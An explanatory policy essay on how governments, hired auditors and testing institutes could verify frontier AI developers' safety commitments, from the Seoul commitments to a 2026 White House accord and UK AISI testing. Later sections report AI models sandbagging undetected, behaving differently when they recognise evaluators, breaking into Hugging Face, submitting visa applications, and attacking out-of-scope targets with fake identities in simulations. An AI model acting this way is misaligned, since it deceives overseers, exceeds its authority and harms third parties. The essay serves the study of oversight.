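# Governments as verifiers of frontier AI developers' safety commitments

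## What the companies promised, and where governments come in

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 most of them have made voluntary public promises to test their models for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to hold a model back if they cannot make it safe enough. The most widely signed set of promises is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), which 16 companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The companies agreed to take advice from "trusted actors", and their only example was the government of the country where each company has its headquarters. The signatories wrote almost nothing about whether that government should also check that a company keeps its word, and people who work on AI policy disagree about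 it.

Most of what the companies promised at Seoul concerns safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which risks they measure, which limits they set and what they do when a model nears those limits. METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic put the first framework into effect that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve frameworks, each with a different name. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework.

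A framework depends on thresholds, the levels of risk or capability at which the developer says a model would be intolerable without further safeguards. One example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is an AI system that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels for each kind of danger. A model at the High level could widen existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the Critical level could open new ones. Because these thresholds are described in words, somebody has to judge whether a given model meets them. A few developers rely on numbers instead, and METR singled out xAI and Magic for their use of benchmark scores. Microsoft deliberately chose qualitative thresholds for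 flexibility.

### From the White House to Seoul

Leading American developers made their first joint promises in July 2023, when they agreed on eight with the Biden administration. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies would have insiders and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous abilities, a practice called red-teaming. They would share information about risks, protect unreleased models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and mark AI-generated audio and video. They would also publish reports on what each new model can and cannot do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

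The list covered only models more powerful than the best one a company already had. It contained no thresholds and no promise to hold anything back. It mentioned governments only in the commitment on sharing information, where the companies undertook to "engage closely" with governments, civil society and academics "as appropriate". The companies meant the arrangement to last until regulation on the same issues took effect.

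Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and co-hosted the second with South Korea six months later. The two governments announced the Seoul commitments on the second summit's opening day, 21 May 2024. The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, listed the large American developers among the signatories, along with Mistral AI of France, Cohere of Canada, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported, bringing the total to 20. Twelve of the 20 had published a framework by December 2025.

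All eight items from the 2023 White House commitments reappear in the preamble to the 2024 Seoul commitments as "current best practices", but the promise to work toward information sharing no longer specifies that this means sharing "among companies and governments". At Seoul, each company also promised to publish the framework before the next summit in France. The companies went well beyond the White House list by promising, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard can keep its risks below the thresholds.

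On 22 May, 27 nations and the European Union agreed in a text of their own to develop shared risk thresholds, with proposals due before the French summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*. Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, said companies would establish thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would "set thresholds where risks become severe". Her division of the work did not assign either group to check whether a company respects its own threshold.

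### Where governments appear in the Seoul text

The commitments consist of eight numbered paragraphs, four of which mention governments in AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

In Paragraph I, the companies commit to assessing the risks of their models, and say they "should also consider" the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". The possible evaluators include independent third parties, home governments and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". The companies do not promise to let a government test their models, to wait for the results, or to follow them. The clause about other bodies is the only place in the text where a government, rather than the company, decides what is appropriate. The US government could use it to name a testing body, whose results American developers should then consider as appropriate.

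Under paragraph II, the companies will set thresholds that "should be defined with input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They should also explain how they chose the thresholds, give examples of situations that would be intolerable, and stay in line with international agreements that their home governments have joined. Input is much weaker than consent, so a company that hears its government's objections and still sets the threshold where it originally wanted has kept this commitment. It also doesn't have to disclose what the government advised. The UK government described the clause slightly more firmly in its press release, writing that companies "will take input", but it kept the words "as appropriate".

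In paragraph VII, the companies promise to be open with the public about how they carry out their commitments, except where publication would increase risk or where it would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. They should still share the more detailed information with trusted actors, including their home governments or a body those governments appoint, again "as appropriate". A developer might hand over an unredacted test report under this clause. The developer decides both what is too sensitive to publish and how much of that to share.

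Paragraph VIII comes closest to verification, because it is the only part of the text that mentions outsiders in connection with a company's adherence to its framework. The companies promise to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of the models, the adequacy of the framework, and the company's adherence to it. They promise only to explain, so a company would keep the promise even if it said that no outsider checks its adherence.

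There is a reasonable case for the words "as appropriate". The first 16 signatories came from at least six countries, and not all of those countries had officials who could give useful advice on, for instance, a threshold for automated cyberattacks. Fewer companies might have signed if government input had been compulsory. But the text doesn't say who judges what is appropriate, so that decision falls to the company. The text also makes government involvement a weaker commitment than the rest, because it says companies "will" assess risks, set thresholds and be transparent, but only that they "should" consider a government's results, take its input and share confidential material with it.

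The drafters' notes define frontier AI, home governments and thresholds but not "trusted actors", so apart from home governments, which are named as an example, a company can choose whom to trust. OpenAI made such a choice in 2026 when it showed its detailed scenarios for biological attacks to "select trusted third parties", according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards.) The notes define "home government" as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, which makes the United States the home government of most leading developers.

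The four paragraphs give governments a role, but no duty or power to verify. Only the companies made promises in the text. No government undertook to give advice, read what it receives or test anything, and none gained a right to demand a document or enter a building. The accountability that the companies accepted in paragraph VI is internal governance, with roles and resources that they assign themselves. They may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. Some who welcomed the commitments said immediately that more would have to follow. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international scientific report on AI safety, said in the UK government's release that the commitments "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, called them a foundation for domestic regulation.

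### Adviser, recipient, verifier

When people speak of a government being "involved" in a developer's safety work, they may mean any of three jobs.

A government that advises on thresholds tells the developer where they should be set. It needs expertise and, for weapons-related thresholds, secret information. It does not need access to any model, and it can finish the work before the model exists.

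A government that receives confidential information from a developer sees documents that the public does not. This can be valuable, because a government that learns in August what a model will be able to do in September has a few weeks to warn hospitals and power companies. But it knows only what the developer chose to write down, and it has no way of noticing if the developer left out a failed test.

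A verifier checks whether the developer did what it promised, using evidence that the developer does not control. This evidence might come from tests the verifier designs and runs itself, records it can demand, or employees it can question in private. The verifier's job differs from the recipient's roughly as auditing a company's accounts differs from reading them.

Paragraph II of the Seoul text gives governments a role as advisers, and paragraph VII makes them recipients of information. The text does not make them verifiers, although government test results under paragraph I could serve as evidence if somebody compared those results with what the company had promised. These roles are easy to confuse. A minister can truthfully say that a developer consulted the government and sent it the full safety report, and a listener may conclude that the government checked whether the developer kept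 its promises.

Three public bodies often come up in debates about who should verify AI developers' safety commitments. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 and became CAISSI in 2026. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models but has no regulatory powers. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

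### One promise, four checks

The central promise is in paragraph IV of the Seoul text, where companies undertake to go on developing and deploying a model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. A verifier would need to make four separate checks to decide whether a developer has kept such a promise.

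| Check | Question | Evidence needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold check | Is the threshold in a sensible place? | The developer's account of how harm could come about, its reasons for drawing the line there, and knowledge of what attackers can already do | The developer; outside scientists; intelligence agencies for the secret part |
| Measurement check | Did the developer measure the capability properly? | The model itself, including versions that do not refuse requests; test designs and full transcripts | The developer, and outside testers as far as it lets them in |
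| Safeguard check | Do the safeguards work? | Determined attacks on the finished system, monitoring logs, security records | Mostly the developer; after release, any user can attack the public product |
| Action check | Did the company act on the result? | Dated decisions, training and deployment logs, testimony from staff | The developer and its employees; only the release itself is public |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good example because it is the first model the company placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the level, and it released the model two days later.

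Under OpenAI's threshold, a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. One could object that this threshold is too high, since a model that did the same to two or three systems with an expert's help might already do enormous damage. One could also ask how many systems count as "many". The reasons for the threshold are in OpenAI's threat models, which describe how severe harm could come about. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews and approves these threat models.

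In biology, OpenAI disclosed more about how it sets such thresholds. For a test in which the model predicts how mutations change a protein's function, OpenAI set a provisional pass mark of 0.60 through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admitted that setting the mark was difficult. Companies also revise their thresholds. Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework now that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A government can advise on thresholds without access to Astra, because it has knowledge that few others have of what hostile states can already do without the model.

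The measurement check is harder to do from outside. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in a browser component that the model must turn into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and broke in using a different one it recalled from its training. So the company built a second test from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Its own experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release.

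Irregular, an outside security lab, also tested Astra. In its tests, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts reported success against hardened software. Both results may be right, because the targets differed and OpenAI gave the model web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular worked without the public internet. But the Critical threshold depends on what counts as "hardened", and a developer in a hurry could have cited Irregular's result as grounds for staying below it. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, but someone without access to the model could not have determined which reading was right.

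Low scores can also be misleading. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when the company instructed Astra to underperform on purpose, the model could do so without detection. A tester can also miss an ability by not trying hard enough to draw it out; Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for doing so. A verifier therefore needs the transcripts and the test set-up as well as the score, and preferably the chance to run its own tests. OpenAI said in August that it would work with "relevant government agencies" to test Astra's capabilities. This puts paragraph I of the Seoul commitments into practice, with the company inviting the agencies to take part.

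For the safeguard check, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for its predecessor. About one attempt in twelve therefore got past the model's refusals, and further layers, such as automated filters and account monitoring, have to catch those. The fullest evidence on whether these safeguards are sufficient is in an internal Safeguards Report, of which OpenAI published a summary. The company had a fair reason to withhold details that might help attackers, and paragraph VII exists for exactly this situation. A government that received the whole report would know much more than the public does, but it would still have to run its own attacks on the system to learn whether the report was accurate. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on the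 report, and the company's leadership determined that the safeguards were good enough. Similarly, at Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision, though the board and an oversight trust must approve when the company's case rests heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

The action check comes last. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks after other OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and stopped Astra work that did not meet its new security rules. This may all be accurate, but outsiders could observe only the release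 on 3 September. At the Critical level, the promise also covers development, which happens inside the company's own computing clusters. The proof would be in logs and dated decisions that OpenAI holds, or in the memory of its staff.

Of the four, the action check is the easiest for a developer to hand to an outsider, because it consists largely of comparing records with rules. Anthropic has promised to commission such a review about once a year from a third party that will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A developer could pass that review every year even if its threshold were set at the wrong level and its tests were too weak to show that a model had crossed it.

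## The case for self-regulation with hired auditors

Anthropic's plan to pay a third party for a yearly review is a small example of a wider approach to verification. Supporters of this approach think developers should regulate themselves and hire outsiders to check their work, while the government brings the companies together and monitors them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies formalized this approach by signing the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on controls, audits and board oversight.

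### Why let developers police themselves?

Supporters argue that the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Trump told reporters after the signing that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). There is some evidence for this view, since OpenAI's experts elicited more capability from GPT-6 Astra than the outside lab Irregular did, although better access may explain the gap just as well as better knowledge.

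Self-regulation is also quick. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The six companies agreed to hire auditors about three months after signing the accord. In Washington, the practical alternative was no new federal rule, because Trump opposes legislation and Congress, as Duball noted, is at an impasse.

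Rules written into law can also become outdated. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in the technology, along with a lack of consensus, had "rendered obsolete" the proposals a House task force had made less than two years earlier. Developers' own thresholds become outdated just as fast, and Anthropic and OpenAI both began revising theirs in 2026. A company can change its threshold in days, but a legislature would have to vote again to change one set in statute. This is a good argument against writing thresholds into law, but a weaker one against a law that only requires a company to follow whatever framework it has published.

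Another argument for self-regulation is that the United States is competing with China. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) of the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump described AI as a race with no "second place" and promised never to "stifle" the technology. Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, spoke that day of the need to win the race and "win safely". The argument counts most against new limits on what companies may build, and verification adds none. Beyond the time the check takes, verification slows only a company that would otherwise have broken its promise.

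Finally, supporters think companies have their own reasons to be careful. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," Trump said, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that safety "is how trust is earned". These incentives work for failures that customers can see and trace to one company, but less well for a weak test or skipped safeguard that does no immediate harm.

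### What the six companies signed

The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. No company based outside the United States signed, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon, which both made the Seoul commitments.

Trump posted the text on his social network, Truth Social. It runs to one page of commitments and one of signatures, under the title "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", the term that Trump that day ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers:

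- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls and monitoring work, and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
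- **An external auditor.** An independent "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

Rugaber and colleagues pointed out that the companies were already doing parts of this or had promised to. The external auditor goes beyond the Seoul commitments, which required no outside check. But the accord is weaker than the Seoul text in another respect, because none of its four layers includes a threshold or a promise to hold a model back.

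The signatories wrote that, over time, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Those present interpreted this in different ways. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took that to mean the job was done. Amodei and Zuckerberg each called the accord "a start".

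Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Johnson described its commitments as voluntary. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and nobody announced a way to enforce the commitments. Trump said the companies would be "policing each other". Rivals do have a motive to expose one another, but they can only report what they can see, and the accord does not give them access to each other's audits. The companies did agree to meet regularly to work out safety standards and best practices, which could at least make their audits comparable.

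### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the signing, Trump said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". He announced them on 4 October as the Super Intelligence Force, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group. Its vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor.

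The Force acted before it had a charter. A model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The Force then told developers to report such incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

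The Force adopted the charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the rapid development of AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The Force is therefore monitoring the accord while also deciding whether the government should take a larger role.

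On 3 December the Force met the six companies and agreed the dates that the accord had lacked. All of them are still ahead. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, set them out from the White House's statement:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
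| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for putting technical controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards that those controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and review whether it is keeping to the accord |

In the last item, the companies say only that they "will aim to" hold the board meeting, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. None of the deadlines requires the auditors to finish any work. The order is also odd, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it settles the minimum standards for the controls the auditor is supposed to assess.

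### The auditor's position

Under the accord, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. An audit firm that wants to be rehired has a reason to go easy on the developer, and a developer that dislikes strict auditors can look for a lenient one.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, pointed out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them. It could also agree to a narrow scope, find nothing wrong within it, and let customers mistake the result for approval of the whole system. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, work to defined criteria and submit to outside quality review.

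Another auditor of technology companies, writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), added that without rules, careless auditors can undercut careful ones. Both critics sell audits. Schellman offers the accredited AI assurance that Desai recommends, and stricter entry requirements would shut out some of its cheaper competitors, which is a reason to be wary of the recommendation. The criticism is easier to accept, because a single page of commitments has little room to define independence.

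The auditor also needs a standard to audit against. Two weeks before the accord, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer. Parts of one are appearing. Desai cites a joint product from the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, which combines an established examination of a company's controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. But testing an agent that a business might buy is much narrower than auditing how a developer trains its next model. For now, each auditor will probably use the "minimum internal standards" that the company it audits writes in January.

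Auditors also need close access to a company to learn enough about it, but that closeness may make them reluctant to report bad news. In an essay on 12 September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier developers, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and a right to publish what they find. This goes well beyond the accord. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people more than to documents, since a million files are as useless as none. But he also warned that auditors who have a desk in the building and drink with the staff on Fridays come to see them as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor who directs a consultancy, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating individual auditors would reduce this risk, but the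 accord does not require it.

The accord provides for the report to go only to the board committee. That is useful if directors would otherwise hear about safety only from managers, but it doesn't help a hospital or a foreign government that wants to know whether a model is dangerous, unless the company decides to share the report. Amodei's scheme would publish the findings, though Anthropic could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. He ruled out removing a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects the redactions to be "a political and commercial question", and it is hard to see how anyone could prove her wrong without reading the unredacted text.

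If the report is bad, the internal team and the board committee are supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. The four layers don't require the company to delay a release in the meantime or to tell the Force. Relying on a company to act on internal warnings is a familiar weakness. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings about security months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face.

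A written report does put directors at somewhat greater legal risk. American courts can hold directors liable for ignoring clear warnings, and people who sue a company can demand its documents. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. A board that has read in an auditor's report that the controls are failing will find it harder to claim ignorance later. But that risk also gives managers a reason to keep the audit's scope narrow and the report's language mild.

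Other critics object to the whole approach. Rugaber and colleagues quoted Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and expected the consequences of incidents like the recent hacks to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. The Associated Press carried no reply from the companies to either critic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to one when he said on television that day that his company was pacing itself, "which includes sometimes not training a model". OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model the day before.

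Some supporters of the accord also want further measures. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but found that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) goes further, arguing that the accord's success depends on binding enforcement or federal oversight.

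### Financial auditing before and after 2002

The accord's design resembles the system of financial oversight at listed American companies, which also have internal controls, staff who test them, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. Much of that system's present form comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after audits had failed badly.

Before the Act, the accounting profession largely regulated itself. Its professional body wrote the auditing standards, and audit firms reviewed one another's work. A company's managers often had the main say in choosing the auditor and could buy consulting from the same firm. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron, which had hidden vast debts, went bankrupt in December 2001, and the scandal put Andersen out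 of business.

Andersen's collapse counts against the argument that reputation keeps auditors honest. The firm's reputation was worth far more than Enron's fees, but the partners who handled the account made the decisions, and they depended heavily on that one client. AI auditors may face even more pressure to please their clients. The accord has six signatories, so a firm that specialises in auditing frontier developers could lose a large part of its market by offending one of them.

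Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies still pay their own auditors, but Congress changed who hires and supervises them. Independent directors, rather than managers, must appoint the auditor, set its pay and oversee its work. The Act bars audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and requires them to change the partner in charge every five years. Chief executives and finance chiefs must personally certify the accounts and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms, sets standards for them, inspects their work and can punish them. Its inspectors still find serious faults in many of the audits they sample, so the reform did not make auditors reliable, but it did give a body other than the client the job of checking their work.

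The accord copies the parts of this system that lie inside the company, but it has no counterpart to the oversight board, the ban on consulting or the penalties. Even before 2002, the American regime was stronger than the accord, because the law required listed companies to publish audited accounts, and investors who relied on false ones could sue. Clayton should know the difference, because from 2017 to 2020 he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the oversight board. Some reformers propose publicly licensed AI auditors, which would supply part of what is missing.

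AI audits differ from financial audits, mostly in ways that put AI audits at a disadvantage. Accountants have agreed rules for what counts as revenue or debt, and they can check a company's figures with its bank and its customers. Nobody outside an AI developer holds a second record of what its model can do. An invoice also stays the same whoever reads it, but in August researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that frontier models behave somewhat differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but models answered employees of AI companies more cautiously. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the lab, told Krywko that newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person, which makes the change in behaviour harder to spot.

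Late findings are also less useful in AI audits than in financial ones. If an accountant finds an error in last year's figures, the company can correct them, but a developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them. An auditor who needs a year may also report on a model that the company has already replaced.

### What a hired auditor could check

The accord fits the safeguard check best. The auditor's job is to assess whether the controls work, including those meant to stop models from breaking into other systems. An auditor with access to the finished product could attack it and count how often the attacks succeed.

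It could also cover part of the measurement check, because the controls must monitor dangerous capabilities. Whether an auditor runs its own tests or only reads the company's results will depend on the contract. An auditor could also do the action check by comparing dated decisions with the company's rules, but those rules would have to come from the company's safety framework, and the company would have to agree to include the framework in the audit.

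The accord does not cover the threshold check. An auditor who asks whether controls work takes the company's limits as given, and would have no reason to object if they were far too high.

Much therefore depends on whom the companies hire by 31 December. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers might use them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and records. Evaluators are better placed to test capabilities and safeguards, while assurance firms are better placed to determine whether the company acted on the results. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" allows a developer to hire only one of the two.

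## The case for government testing by agreement

Under the White House accord, developers will pay the auditors who assess them. Government testers don't depend on developers for fees, and in Britain and the United States they already examine frontier models before release. They do this under voluntary agreements, and the company still decides whether to release the model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, thinks it would be good if the United States could do what UK AISI does.

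### Secret knowledge and candour

Some dangers are hard to test for without secret knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon is correct, a tester must know how the weapons work, and American law restricts much of that knowledge to people with a security clearance. Anthropic therefore turned to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which began testing the company's models for nuclear risks in 2024. Secret knowledge also helps in testing models' hacking abilities, because intelligence agencies know which flaws hostile states already exploit. UK AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough at hacking to fall under the government's review scheme.

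This argument applies to only part of what government testers do. Much of their work requires skill and access but no secret information, so a private lab with the same access could do it too.

The other main argument is that developers will be more open with a tester that cannot punish them. If a regulator can fine a developer for a weak safeguard, the developer's lawyers have a reason to hand over only what the law requires. Some evidence suggests that companies do open up to testers without that power. After UK AISI published its pre-deployment test of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, it received a newer version of the model to test. Its staff have also run test attacks on the internal monitors that developers use to watch their own models.

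But companies may be cooperating to avoid regulation. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that the leading developers recognised that they needed to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". They also wanted to get defensive hacking tools to the people who protect computer systems. If companies are open with a government partner because they fear regulation, they might share less with a government that ruled it out. The existing agreements can't settle this, because no government has tried them with the threat of regulation entirely gone.

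### One test, from agreement to system card

UK AISI examined GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026. UK AISI has no power to demand a model, so it needs the developer's agreement to run such a test. In September 2025 the institute described its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and that December it agreed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers tests of dangerous capabilities, tests of safeguards, and research on how society can withstand AI's effects.

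The company then gives the testers access to a version of the model. With Astra, UK AISI could read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Not every outside tester gets this access. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, didn't have it for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with an older model.

Testers check for dangerous capabilities by setting tasks that a real attacker would have to complete. UK AISI's hacking tests include "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which the model must carry out a long attack stage by stage. The newer version of Mythos Preview was the first to complete both of the institute's ranges. The version that UK AISI tested before deployment had not completed both, so a result for one version can be out of date within weeks.

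UK AISI's results on Astra suggested that the length of the tasks a model can complete without writing out any reasoning may have grown about tenfold. This worried OpenAI because the company relies partly on reading a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

UK AISI also built a new test of whether Astra would stay within the limits of its task. Models had recently been caught attacking real open-source projects, whose code many other programs use, and the institute wanted to know whether Astra would do the same. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Everything was simulated, with other AI models writing the responses to Astra's commands, so nothing it did could reach a real network.

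When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In some runs it tried to get malicious code accepted into a simulated project, using fake identities or first winning trust with honest contributions. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it went after outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often (81%) tried to ask the user's permission for certain actions, but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In a separate test, UK AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted.

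Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in it. If it attacked only when it had worked out that the targets were fake, the 12% figure would be much weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network. But models from other companies have attacked real systems after wrongly stating that they were in a simulation. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments on this when OpenAI published the results in Astra's system card.

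OpenAI's own testing was more reassuring. The company replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks and used a monitor to flag serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission or disabling monitoring. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. But UK AISI reported on 28 September that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI replayed ordinary work, while UK AISI put the model in a situation where breaking the rules would help it succeed. OpenAI's count alone would not have shown that Astra was worse in this respect.

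In safeguard tests, by contrast, the tester poses as a malicious user and tries to get forbidden help. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described how the UK AISI team that does this, led by Xander Davies, got past the safeguards on an earlier OpenAI model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. Six hours of expert work is a real obstacle for a casual user but a small one for a criminal gang. In December 2025, the institute found that every system it tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass, although safeguards had improved and protection varied between companies, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

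The team then reports its findings to the company. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Davies said. A fix in one model can also help the next, and attacks that worked once can be reused to test later models. OpenAI checked that Astra resists the attacks that had worked in earlier rounds of testing. UK AISI cannot require any of this, and if a company decided to tolerate a weakness, the institute's main recourse would be to publish what it could without helping attackers.

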